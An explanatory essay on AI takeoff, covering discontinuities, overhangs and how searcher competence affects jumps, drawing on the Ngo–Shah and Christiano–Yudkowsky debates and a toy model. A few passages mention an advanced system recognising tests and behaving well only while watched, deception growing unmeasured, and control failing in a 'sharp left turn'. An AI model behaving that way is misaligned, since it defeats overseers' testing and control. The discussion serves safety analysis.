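# Optimisation competence, discontinuity and overhang in AI takeoff

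## What are a discontinuity, an overhang and optimisation competence?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows how abrupt it would be. Researchers disagree about whether progress should come in bigger or smaller jumps if the people and machines that develop AI are worse at finding improvements. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that the jumps would be bigger, because developers who are bad at finding improvements leave potential unused until a late idea releases it all at once. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that jumps come from fundamental insights, which only good developers find.

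Each answer sounds right on its own, but they may well be about different things, because "abrupt", "potential" and "worse at finding improvements" each have several meanings in this debate.

### Fast and discontinuous

Most people who classify takeoffs do so by duration. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, considers this roughly the common usage. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses economic growth instead, and counts a takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year.

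A takeoff that is "slow" by Christiano's test would still be fast. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, some six times the recent rate, and the one-year doubling could follow soon after. The test identifies growth that passes through an intermediate stage, but doesn't specify how long the whole process takes. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* objects to the label because a smooth takeoff might well finish sooner in calendar time than a sharp one, since AI helps to make more AI from an early stage.

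So speed and continuity need separate scales, and the AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, treats them that way. A discontinuity, or jump, is an advance that brings at once what the earlier trend would have taken years to bring. Progress can be very fast without one. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year until about the time of the first jet-propelled car, and then by 164 miles per hour a year. Yet when AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) compared each record with linear progress across the whole history, none came more than ten years early. The new records followed one another so closely that no single one had far to leap. (When the researchers split the history into several shorter trends they did find four jumps, the largest of 25 years, so the verdict is a little fragile.)

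### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts built its measure for cases like these. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, gives the size of a discontinuity as the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. The calculation takes the part of an advance that exceeds the trend's prediction and divides it by the trend's yearly rate:

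size in years = (new value − value the trend predicted) ÷ yearly rate of the trend

Suppose the best water pump of 1900 moves 100 litres a minute, and the record has been rising by 4 litres a minute each year. At that rate, the record would reach 140 litres a minute in 1910. Instead, an engineer introduces a pump that year that moves 220. The extra 80 litres a minute equals 20 years of progress at the old rate, so the new pump is a 20-year discontinuity.

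AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets thresholds of ten years for a "moderate" discontinuity and a hundred for a "large" one. The invented pump is a moderate discontinuity, and would have had to move 540 litres a minute to count as a large one. The researchers also call a jump "robust" if, in a researcher's judgement, it clearly departs from a well-established trend. If the earlier data are few or noisy, a point off the trend line is not very surprising.

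Many trends grow by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, so a jump's size in years of progress is calculated from ratios. A thousandfold jump is about ten doublings, which equals roughly 350 years of progress on a measure that had been growing by 2 per cent a year, but only ten years on one that had been doubling every year. A thirtyfold jump on the second measure would equal about five years of progress and miss even the lower threshold, though it might transform whatever depends on that measure. The thresholds are therefore better suited to ships and bridges than to a field as fast-moving as AI, where a jump of two or three years could matter a good deal.

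The method also subtracts the time that has actually passed. If a field stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, AI Impacts does not count the recovery as a discontinuity. This matters for Ngo's argument, in which a long period of little or no progress comes before the late idea. If nobody improves on the 1900 pump for ten years and then somebody builds one that moves 140 litres, the field is back on its old trend line and the jump has size zero. But suppose the record had risen by 1 litre a year, to 109 in 1909, and a researcher fits the trend to that slow decade alone. The same 140-litre pump in 1910 then adds 31 litres in one year, which is 31 years of progress at the slow rate, and it counts as a 30-year jump after the year that passed is subtracted. Whether the release of stored-up potential counts as a discontinuity therefore depends on which past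 period the researcher uses to fit the trend.

Whether there is a discontinuity depends even more on what one measures. For cotton ginning (removing the seeds from the fibre), AI Impacts lists eight possible metrics, from pounds cleaned per worker per day to the number of injuries, and a new machine need not jump on all of them. For the speed of a short message, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, of 1858, was a jump equal to more than two thousand years of earlier progress, since the alternative was a ship that took over a week. For long messages there was no jump, and arguably no progress, because the cable was so slow. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that it needed 16 hours for a message of 98 words, and that anyone with more than about 1,400 words to send would have done better to put them on the ship.

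Steady progress on some measures can also produce a jump on another. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further year by year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until its range reached about 1,600 miles. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, because all the gains in speed since 1903 entered the transatlantic record at once. The record advanced by centuries of progress at its previous rate in a day, although aircraft had improved smoothly. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first aircraft had had the range in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

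Even when the measure is fixed, whether progress looks like a jump can depend on the shape of the assumed trend. The *Great Eastern*, an 1850s steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, whose growth rate keeps rising. A forecast that AI "will jump" is therefore rather uninformative unless the forecaster names a measure and a trend.

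### Overhang

An overhang is potential that existing resources allow but nobody yet knows how to use. For example, a kitchen might have a full larder and a dozen ovens, but no cook who knows how to make bread. As soon as one cook learns a recipe, the kitchen can bake bread in all twelve ovens. The more ovens the owner installs before then, the more bread the kitchen can bake on the first day.

A hardware overhang exists when there is enough computing hardware to run powerful AI but nobody has yet developed the algorithms. According to AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, if there is enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone writes the software, there will probably be a great many such systems soon after the first. The hardware need not have been idle, since its owners can divert it from other work. If the software comes first, while computing is still expensive, powerful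 AI will start out expensive and rare.

The missing ingredient is an insight, a new idea that changes what people can do with given resources. A field's backlog is the stock of ideas it could already use but has not found. Some evidence suggests that backlogs can be large. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* gives an example from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, solving a standard production-planning problem became 43 million times faster. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. With the algorithms of 2003, a user in 1988 could have solved the problem about 43,000 times faster on the machines already available.

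However, the figure doesn't show whether the progress was abrupt. A factor of 43,000 over fifteen years averages slightly more than one doubling a year, and a long run of small improvements could produce it as easily as one great idea. An overhang is a stock that can be used up slowly. If the cooks get the bread recipe in twenty parts, each of which makes the loaf a little better, the kitchen uses up its overhang without a jump.

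Writers on AI also use "hardware overhang" for a surplus that isn't caused by missing ideas. Suppose governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years while chips continue to improve. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train systems on far more computing power than before, and a burst of growth may follow. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes this worry about a pause, and reports that a search through other technologies found no examples of it. Here a rule holds the hardware back, and the date it ends can be known in advance, unlike the date of an insight. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* uses the term in another way, pointing out that once training ends, the machines used to train an AI can run large numbers of copies of it. That kind of surplus could arise without a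 pause or a late discovery. Some authors also say "algorithmic overhang" when hardware has outrun algorithms, as a commenter on *Prediction we are in an algorithmic overhang* complained, so it helps to check whether an author means a surplus of hardware or of algorithms.

### Three parts of competence

Optimisation competence is how good a searcher is at finding the improvements open to it. The searcher may be a research field, a company, an AI system or natural selection, which tries out variants and keeps some of them without intending to. People who argue about takeoff tend to treat competence as a single quantity, which hides differences that have opposite effects.

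Suppose two workshops make pumps. In the first, the mechanics try every new valve and gasket within a month of thinking of it, but none of them will ever work out the physics behind a new kind of pump. The performance of their best pump rises in small steps and then levels off. The second workshop employs a brilliant theorist who does work out the physics, but it also leaves an obvious valve untried for thirty years. The performance of its best pump may jump twice, once because of the theorist's discovery and once because the workshop took so long to try the valve.

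The two workshops are poor searchers for different reasons. The first could never have found the theory because it lacks the power to find hard ideas. The second overlooked the valve because it doesn't try simple ideas promptly. Shah's argument is about people like those in the first workshop, and Ngo's is about people like those in the second, so both can be right.

The third element is the aim of the search, or what the searcher selects for, which is easy to mistake for skill. In the First World War the German army built a gun that shelled Paris from 75 miles away. Its shells rose about 25 miles, while the previous record that Grace could find was around one mile. AI Impacts scores this as a 227-year jump in altitude. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth the trouble. It was inaccurate and fired small shells, and the army wanted it mainly to frighten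 Parisians. If that is right, the record had stayed low because earlier gunmakers were not trying to reach high altitudes, and more skilled gunmakers with the same aims would not have raised it.

A long flat stretch on a graph followed by a leap can have three explanations. The idea may have been hard until somebody finally had the power to reach it, it may have been easy but nobody had bothered, or nobody may have wanted the result. Only in the second case does low competence cause the jump. Any answer to the question about takeoff has to distinguish between power, competence and demand, because increasing one can make progress smoother while increasing another makes it more abrupt.

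### Why abruptness matters for safety

Jumps are a practical worry because they leave less warning. Developers now learn about many faults in AI systems by releasing a system and watching what goes wrong. CeSIA's textbook gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. When a developer discovers one, they patch it in the next version. The textbook argues that in a fast takeoff, developers might have to fix every such fault before release, because a later system could become too powerful to modify safely before a fix was ready.

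A jump adds a different difficulty, which can arise even when there is plenty of time. Confidence in a safety method comes from tests on existing systems. Those tests are decent evidence about the next system if it is only slightly more capable, but a system ten years ahead of the trend may do things that no tested system could, such as recognising a test and behaving well only while it lasts, so the old results may not apply to it. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* adds that after a burst of catch-up growth, safety researchers would have had less time with cutting-edge models, and the rest of society less time to get used to each level of ability.

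Smooth progress doesn't guarantee safety either. A takeoff can pass through every intermediate stage but spend only a week in each, and a dangerous ability can appear suddenly even when the underlying trends are steady, much as the Atlantic crossing did.

The link to competence also affects what one should want from AI research. Quicker and more thorough researchers, human or artificial, would make takeoff smoother if jumps come mostly from simple ideas that were overlooked, but they may cause jumps if these come mostly from deep insights.

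## Did humans appear suddenly because evolution was a poor optimiser?

Human evolution is the most commonly cited example in arguments that takeoff will be abrupt. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* gives the usual argument: evolution took only a few million years, which is very quick by its standards, to get from apes no more capable than chimpanzees to humans, who developed language, art and science and came to dominate the world. If natural selection could produce such a leap, perhaps AI developers will too.

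Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, argues that a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have opened up a huge range of abilities at once, because natural selection works by adding genes, and not very many of them. In the written exchange Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he says that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of humanity's "brain tech" but not a tenth of its impact. Selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and the same brains later managed nuclear engineering without being selected for it. Human brains are also only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and an AI developer can quadruple the computing power behind a system fairly easily.

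### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano answered this argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology because selection hardly ever favoured those that were good at it. The skills a chimpanzee needs to survive overlap only slightly with those needed to design tools or pass on knowledge. So it shouldn't be surprising if some simple change would make chimpanzees far better at those things, just as it isn't surprising that the altitude record for shells jumped once an army wanted to shell Paris.

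Evolution also selects for different skills as a species and its surroundings change. A skill that made no difference to survival can start to matter a great deal, and selection for it then begins quite suddenly. Christiano grants that evolution always favours fitness and that intelligence eventually made humans very fit. But selection can't favour a trait now because it will help an animal's great-grandchildren. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, while most of the benefit of culture goes to the group.

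AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems and will continue to select for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to grow fairly smoothly even if other properties of AI systems change suddenly. He concedes that something like a sudden change of target often happens during the training of a single model, but denies that it happens to the research community as a whole.

He also argues that the human case is only limited evidence that intelligence improves in jumps. Suppose that, even if intelligence normally improves smoothly, there was a one-in-three chance that selection would neglect culture for ages and then produce humans suddenly. The sudden appearance of humans then has a probability of at least one third if intelligence improves smoothly, and at most one if it improves in jumps. It can therefore multiply the odds in favour of jumps by at most three, raising a probability of 50 per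 cent to 75 per cent. In general, if the chance of selection behaving this way was *s*, the odds can rise by a factor of at most 1/*s*.

Yudkowsky doubts that *s* is large. He says that theories that explain away the few awkward data points are usually not very probable in advance, and that this one doesn't explain in any detail why the curve for AI should be smooth. He also thinks the human case is informative whatever evolution was selecting for, because it shows that for some possible minds, a small change in design produces a large gain in ability.

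I don't think the two are quite as far apart here as the tone of the exchange suggests.

Yudkowsky accepts that the curve should look at least somewhat different when developers select for generality on purpose. He also finds it very plausible that AI systems will become general at an earlier and weaker stage than animals did. He and Christiano still disagree about how long the world would then have before much stronger systems arrived. Christiano expects a new process to overtake an old one when the two are about equally fast, as cultural evolution overtook biological evolution, rather than to start out thousands of times faster. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory the two had been equally fast. Christiano's claim requires that such a moment existed, but it could have been very brief.

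### Why other animals have so little culture

Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) splits Christiano's reply into two claims and turns each into a question. The first is whether there are simple changes to chimpanzees, or other animals, that would make them much better at accumulating culture. The second is whether humans will continually pursue all the simple yet powerful changes to their AI systems. Ngo puts the chance of a "yes" at 50 per cent for the first and 30 per cent for the second, but warns that both questions are very hard to pin down. He asks about culture instead of technology or science because it is much easier to say what a primitive form of culture would look like.

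According to Ngo, chimpanzees have good memories and decent social skills but lack the skills for passing on culture, such as language, imitation and teaching. Nonhuman animals don't have even a rudimentary language, though parrots can form words perfectly well. He considers three explanations for this.

He gives 40 per cent to the idea that advanced cultural skills aren't much use to a species until its other abilities are close to human level. In support he cites work by the researchers Lewis and Laland, which suggests that culture becomes more valuable at an accelerating rate as copying becomes more accurate. Imagine that one animal invents a way to crack nuts, a second learns it from the first, a third from the second, and so on until somebody gets it wrong. If each learner copies the skill correctly with probability *p*, the average number of animals that ever have it, counting the inventor,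 is

expected length of the chain = 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

At 90 per cent accuracy the chain is ten animals long on average, and at 95 per cent it is twenty. Going from 50 to 55 per cent would have lengthened it only from 2 to about 2.2. So if better brains slowly raised copying accuracy, the value of culture would have stayed low for a very long time and then risen sharply. Ngo adds that culture may be more valuable in a larger group, and that the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's work links the growth of human brains to the growth of social groups.

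A commenter objected that skills differ in how hard they are to copy. Catching a fish, for example, is easier to teach than building a house. Each skill may switch suddenly from dying out to lasting, but if skills switch at different times, the total number in a population could still rise gradually. Ngo agreed that the argument wasn't conclusive, but replied that copying accuracy probably matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others, as they are in human culture. That seems right, since a group that loses a basic skill also loses whatever depends on it, but it doesn't establish how steeply the total would rise.

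Ngo gives the highest probability, 45 per cent, to the explanation that cultural skills would have been useful but selection didn't directly favour them, which fits Christiano's reply. A speaker gains nothing without a listener, listeners may be deceived, and a listener who learns something valuable may never return the favour. But chimpanzees behave altruistically in other ways, and altruism seems to have overcome similar obstacles by starting among relatives. Ngo finds it hard to see why early culture couldn't have done the same if it was even more useful. He keeps the figure high because he can imagine people breeding chimpanzees strictly for cultural skill and getting results within a few thousand years.

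The remaining 15 per cent goes to the possibility that cultural skills were too complex for such animals to acquire. Human infants learn language very easily, but that ability may depend on a great deal of earlier selection for general intelligence. If so, AI systems might still gain a skill suddenly once they had the abilities it depends on, even if their developers had wanted it all along.

Evolution offers few other cases to compare. Ngo mentions the origin of many-celled animals and the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared, as plausible leaps. He also considers invasive species and runaway sexual selection (the process often held responsible for the peacock's tail), but thinks the target changed in both, rather than a species quickly becoming much fitter in the same surroundings. Those two cases support Christiano a little.

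### Which answer favours an abrupt takeoff?

Commenters on Ngo's post disagreed about whether a "yes" to the question about animals would support or weaken the case for an abrupt takeoff. One thought "no" would support it. If no simple change would have given chimpanzees culture, then there is a sharp threshold in what minds can do, and developers who train larger and larger neural networks should expect to hit one too. Another commenter thought "yes" would support it, because if simple changes made apes far more capable, simple changes may do the same for neural networks. If only complicated changes had such effects, there would be little reason to expect anyone to find them. Shah also read the question this way, and thought the answer was obviously yes, because humans did evolve.

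Ngo then explained that by a simple change he meant one that a fairly short period of moderate selection for early culture could produce, say 100,000 years. A change can be small without being simple in this sense. A stirrup is easy to make, for example, but working on stirrups doesn't help people who have no horses. If culture was like that, the final change could have been tiny and the answer to Ngo's question would still be "no". His "yes" means that an optimiser that selected for culture would have benefited from it early, which supports Christiano. A "yes" in Shah's sense only means that small changes can have large effects, which leaves plenty of room for jumps.

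The commenter who favoured "no" also multiplied the probabilities. Christiano's reply works only if the answer to both questions is "yes", and the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so Ngo should have been about 85 per cent confident that the reply fails. Yet he had reported only a small shift towards a very fast takeoff. The multiplication assumes that the two answers are independent, which Ngo doubted. But even if they aren't, the chance of two "yes" answers can't exceed 30 per cent, so the reply would still fail with a probability of at least 70 per cent.

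Ngo answered that the discussion had gone down about four levels from the original question. At each level he lost some confidence that he was arguing about the right thing, and by the bottom he was leaving out most of the considerations that matter. That is a reasonable defence, but a more specific one is that his question about AI sets a stricter test than Christiano's position requires. Ngo asks whether developers will *continually* pursue *all* simple and powerful changes, and they can fail that test by neglecting a single good idea for a few years. Progress can stay fairly smooth while developers miss many ideas, provided no single idea is worth too much. Even if Christiano's reply fails, the argument from evolution only recovers whatever force it had before he made it.

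Ngo does have good reasons for the low figure. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*, and he sees similarly large oversights in many other sciences. He doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. Researchers today can at least study humans for clues about what an intelligent system needs, although Ngo notes that they understand rather little about how human intelligence works.

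### Evolution "wasn't trying"

Shah mainly objected to the idea that evolution had been bad at something. As he understood Christiano's argument, evolution "wasn't trying" to produce culture, which is different from trying and failing. Shah would have preferred to drop words like "trying" and "dumb" and talk only about what a process selects for. In those terms, the argument is that natural selection did not select for early culture or intelligence, but AI developers will.

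His example was a physicist who needs abstract algebra for work on general relativity. Years of physics have taught her a lot of mathematics, so she learns the algebra much faster than most people would. Her skill at algebra stays flat for years and then leaps, while her skill at physics rises steadily. It would be odd to call the flat years an oversight in how she learned algebra, because she wasn't yet trying to learn it.

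Ngo replied that the two descriptions are roughly equivalent. Culture turned out to be extremely good for fitness, so one can say either that evolution didn't select for culture or that it selected for fitness badly. Christiano's essay describes it both ways. Shah accepted that the second description wasn't false but thought it useless for prediction. One could also say that the physicist had been pursuing algebra all along, very inefficiently, but that wouldn't help us predict what she will study next.

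Both explanations fit the past, but they lead to different forecasts for AI because they disagree about which feature of evolution a research field must share to produce the same kind of leap. If the cause was evolution's aim, even incompetent developers should make smooth progress in usefulness as long as they measure it. Shah said he would still expect continuous progress if humans were as "dumb" at optimisation as evolution but kept judging their systems by how useful they are. If the cause was evolution's incompetence, the forecast depends on how good the developers are at optimisation, and Ngo's worry about unused potential building up applies to them directly.

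Shah asked a question that could in principle decide between the two: would a monkey born with a mutation that gave it a little culture have more offspring? If it would, and the trait would have spread through the species given the chance, then selection was slow to produce an improvement that was within reach. If it wouldn't, then even a much better search for individual fitness would not have found culture any sooner. The monkey would probably gain little under Ngo's 45 per cent explanation, because speakers are unreliable and listeners ungrateful, or under his 40 per cent explanation, because a little culture isn't much use to any monkey. On either explanation, evolution is a weak example of a jump caused by low competence.

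However, the two explanations still differ over AI. Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys and always select those that seem closest to building a technological civilisation. Shah was confident that these monkeys would progress much more continuously than our ancestors did, at least if the breeders could also reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking that their progress would be about as abrupt as ours. If early culture is close to worthless, the breeders would have to select for something that doesn't yet help the monkeys do anything, and know that it would become valuable later. A company that selects its AI systems for immediate usefulness might not select for such a trait.

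### Developers may also select for the wrong thing

Shah's position depends on developers selecting for what they want. Ngo doubts that they always can. Developers may know roughly which abilities they want a system to have but be unable to specify them to the training process, so they get somewhat different ones. Ngo calls this problem capabilities misspecification. It may be hard to give good feedback on the work they care about, to build a suitable training environment, or to make several AI systems interact in the right way. A developer might instead train a system on whatever demanding tasks are easiest to score, and hope that the resulting skills carry over to everything else. Ngo gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which was trained to predict text and gained abilities such as translation as a by-product. Training resembles natural selection in this respect, since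 selection for skills such as making sharp stone tools also produced humans who could do nuclear engineering.

Christiano concedes part of this for individual models, but he answers that the mismatch hasn't mattered for the field as a whole. Ngo considers that plausible and points out that one could say the same of AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Those systems have caused trouble only in isolated cases so far, but many researchers expect the problem to get worse as systems become more general.

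Still, developers have a second round of selection that evolution never had, because they can try out a finished model, see what it is useful for, and change the next one. Misspecification can therefore cause a surprise within a generation of models, but developers would have to misjudge usefulness for several generations in a row before a very large amount of potential built up. People can also make up for a model's weaknesses. Ngo notes that an AI system can be valuable while doing only part of a job, because a human does the rest, whereas an animal in the wild has to be good at everything it needs to do. Both points are reasons to expect usefulness to grow smoothly. They apply less to abilities that developers don't test for, such as skill at deception, which could grow a good deal before anyone measured them.

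### An overhang peculiar to evolution

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that culture made such a difference when it came because it released a huge capacity for learning that animal brains already had. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become far more general and methods for keeping it under control stop working.

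Animals learn throughout their lives, but in Pope's account they pass on only their genes, so what they have learned is lost when they die. He assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second. Over a generation of 20 years this comes to about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution takes a single step. Once humans could teach their children, some of that learning survived. Even if only one part in ten thousand did, culture would have accumulated information about 100,000 times faster than genes. These figures are very rough, since nobody knows how to compare one update in a brain with one step of natural selection, but even if they were too high by a factor of a thousand, culture would still have been about 100 times faster.

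This was an overhang in the full sense. The brains existed and each generation used them, but almost all of what they produced was lost because there was no way to pass it on. Pope thinks individual brains improved smoothly throughout and the sudden change came only when culture removed this one bottleneck.

He sees nothing comparable in AI. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, which they plan using small models. They don't use a billion times more computing power on learning they will throw away than on learning they will keep. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but each also uses several times as much computing power as the last. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used about 11 per cent as much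 as the newest, so even reusing their training perfectly would add little.

AI development may also lose some of what its systems learn, though less than evolution did. What a language model works out during a conversation is normally lost unless a developer trains a later model on the transcript. Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible, either because AI systems speed up AI research or because they gather new training data for themselves. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, since neither would suddenly introduce a learning process thousands of times faster than any before it.

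Pope concludes that forecasts of AI progress should not cite evolution at all, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from historical comparison, because we often understand the mechanism behind a past event and it rarely carries over exactly. The objection is fair, since evolution did leave an enormous amount of potential unused for a very long time, which is some evidence that searchers can do so. But Pope's explanation weakens the case for a similarly large leap in AI, because the size of the human leap came from a kind of waste that AI developers mostly avoid.

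Other critics dispute the biology. One pointed out that animals had a good deal of culture before humans appeared, and that chimpanzees raised without it apparently die in the wild. If so, learning did not vanish completely with each generation, and Pope needs to explain why chimpanzee culture never took off. Another found it suspicious that general reasoning and cumulative culture seem to have arisen at about the same time, since outstanding individual scientists and inventors suggest that reasoning contributes a lot by itself. Pope could reply that chimpanzees copy too inaccurately for knowledge to build up, much as Lewis and Laland's work would suggest. But then the overhang opened only when copying became accurate enough, and Ngo's original question was whether selection could have produced accurate copying much earlier.

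## Does a worse searcher produce more jumps or fewer?

Shah and Ngo also argued about whether low competence causes jumps in general, which the example of human evolution doesn't settle. Shah noticed that Ngo's view implies we should expect more discontinuities the "dumber" human developers are. He found this "kind of wild", because he thought people who understand more can find more of the fundamental insights that lead to discontinuities. His example was nuclear weapons.

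Ngo replied that developers can be bad at their work in different ways. They may take a long time to notice a big breakthrough, and an overhang builds up in the meantime. They might also be incapable of big breakthroughs, and he agreed that this would make discontinuities less likely. So his argument applies only to people who can find powerful ideas but are slow to do it. He thinks AI researchers fit that description because they are smart enough to find simple, powerful changes when they look in the right direction, but will spend long periods looking in the wrong one.

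Shah said he would find this much more believable if Ngo could show that developers don't select their AI systems for intelligence. Shah seems to be asking for more than Ngo's argument requires. AI researchers can want intelligence and still look for it in the wrong place, as they did when they dismissed neural networks. Ngo also has reason to expect more such mistakes, because a training algorithm fills in the details of a neural network, and researchers don't understand those details or the algorithm's choices very well. Their hunches about which big changes would help are therefore only loosely connected to what makes the networks work.

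Ngo found it hard to separate the skill of the searchers from the landscape they search, meaning how usefulness varies from one possible design to the next. Very clever developers might find a smooth path through a jagged landscape. Developers much "dumber" than evolution might take a jagged path through a smooth one, because they would build up massive hardware overhangs while waiting for the key insights. Shah didn't think people were nearly that bad. He said humans may be poor at long-term optimisation on some absolute scale, but they are far better at it than evolution. This is surely true, but a field far better than evolution can still miss an idea for twenty years, which is plenty of time for computing power to build up.

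Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, contains an earlier version of Ngo's argument. In this version, the delay comes from the difficulty of the ideas rather than from any fault in the researchers. If the software comes early, there is little spare hardware, so at first takeoff can go no faster than hardware improves. If it comes decades later, a large hardware overhang can make takeoff very sharp. Sandberg concludes that it is hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

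He and Shulman suspect that extra researchers wouldn't shorten the delay by much. Some experiments can't begin until others have finished, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten. But the size of the overhang depends on how long the delay lasts, whatever causes it. An easy idea that poor researchers overlook for thirty years leaves as much potential unused as an equally valuable hard idea that takes excellent researchers thirty years to find.

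### A model with one idea

The following model is only an illustration, and neither Ngo nor Shah proposed it. Suppose a new kitchen gets one oven each year, and each oven bakes 100 loaves a day. A better recipe, which the cooks could use from the start if they knew it, would double that to 200. If they discover it after ten years, when they have ten ovens, daily output jumps from 1,000 loaves to 2,000. The extra 1,000 loaves equal ten years of progress at the old rate. Growth is also faster after the jump, because each new oven adds 200 loaves instead of 100.

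In general, let capability grow by *a* each year without the idea and by *a* + *k* with it. The idea becomes usable at time 0. A searcher who finds it after *T* years gets all the growth it has missed:

size of the jump in years of earlier progress = *kT* ÷ *a*

Suppose the searcher finds the idea at a constant rate of λ per year, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. A higher λ means a more competent searcher. (A harder idea would also lower λ, so comparisons between searchers only make sense for the same idea.) The jump exceeds *J* years only if the wait exceeds *t* = *Ja*/*k*. If we also ask that it happen within *H* years, then

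chance of a jump of more than *J* years = exp(−λ*t*) − exp(−λ*H*)

The term exp(−λ*t*) is the chance that the searcher still hasn't found the idea after *t* years. The formula subtracts the chance that the searcher still hasn't found it after *H* years, when time runs out.

Suppose *k* equals *a*, as in the kitchen example, *J* is ten years (AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity), and *H* is thirty years. The wait then has to last between ten and thirty years.

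| λ per year | Average wait | Chance of a jump of over 10 years within 30 years | The same chance, if the searcher finds the idea within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 13% | 13% |
| 0.055 | 18 years | 38% | 48% |
| 0.005 | 200 years | 9% | 65% |

The chance of a jump is close to zero for very good searchers, who find the idea before much potential has built up, and for very bad ones, who don't find it in time. The chance peaks at a rate of λ = ln(*H*/*t*)/(*H* − *t*), which is about 0.055 here. Above that rate, a worse searcher is more likely to produce a jump, as Ngo argues, but below it a worse searcher is less likely to, as Ngo granted for people incapable of big breakthroughs.

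The deadline is the only reason a bad searcher makes fewer jumps in this model. Extending it from 30 years to 100 raises the chance of a jump from 9 to 34 per cent for the searcher with a λ of 0.005. With no deadline, the second term disappears and worse searchers are always more likely to make a big jump, because every searcher eventually finds the idea and worse ones tend to find it later.

The last column of the table leaves out the cases where the searcher never finds the idea in time. The worse searcher always has the higher figure there too. The relevant column depends on whether takeoff requires the idea. If AI can't get far beyond human level without it, a takeoff within thirty years requires somebody to find it in that time, so the last column applies and Ngo is right over the whole range. If AI can get there by other means, a searcher who never finds the idea still has a takeoff,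 but without that jump.

Smaller jumps are much more common. A searcher who takes five years on average has a 55 per cent chance of a three-year jump, but only a 13 per cent chance of a ten-year one. Three years of progress is a lot in a field as fast as AI, so even quite competent developers could cause trouble by being slow.

### When waiting enlarges the jump

In the model, the idea becomes more valuable as the searcher waits. Ngo points out that this depends on how insights combine with compute (computing power). The two are complements if an insight is worth more when compute is plentiful, and substitutes if it is worth less. The recipe and the ovens are complements, because the recipe improves what every oven produces. A timetable for sharing an oven is a substitute for more ovens, because it helps a lot in a kitchen with one oven and hardly at all in a kitchen with twelve.

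If compute and insights are complements, growth in compute makes the jumps from late insights bigger. If they are substitutes, growth in compute smooths out the jumps by gradually making up for insights that researchers have missed. Ngo was very uncertain which applies to AI. His best guess was that compute and insights were substitutes when researchers relied on expert knowledge of each task, but had since become complements.

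Suppose an idea would be worth twenty years of progress at time 0, but loses one year of value for every year it goes unfound. It then causes a jump of more than ten years only if the searcher finds it within ten years. The four searchers in the table, from best to worst, do so with chances of over 99.9, 86, 42 and 5 per cent. In this case, worse searchers make fewer big jumps over the whole range, as Shah expected, though for a different reason. In a middle case, where the idea is worth the same whenever it is found, competence affects the date of the jump but not its size.

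The middle case may be more common than the kitchen example suggests. Suppose the owner doubles the number of ovens every year instead of adding one. The recipe still doubles output, so it is worth one year of progress whether the cooks find it in the second year or the thirtieth. Finding it later adds more loaves because there are more ovens, but by then an ordinary year of progress adds more loaves too.

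Compute for AI tends to grow exponentially, so an insight that only makes every machine ten times as useful gives a jump worth the same number of years of progress whenever it comes. Delay enlarges that jump only if the insight helps large systems by a bigger *factor* than small ones. Ngo's argument therefore applies only to methods that get more out of each further doubling of compute. But a late tenfold improvement still makes far more AI available at once than an early one would have, which could matter for safety even if the jump is modest relative to the trend.

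### Ideas that only good searchers reach

The model also gives every searcher a fair chance of finding the same idea, but Shah's point was that better searchers can find different ones. To include this, suppose there is also a deep idea, worth fifty years of progress no matter when somebody finds it, and that each searcher is twenty times slower to find it than to find the simple one. Within thirty years, the best of the four searchers has a 78 per cent chance of finding the deep idea, and the worst has a chance of less than one per cent.

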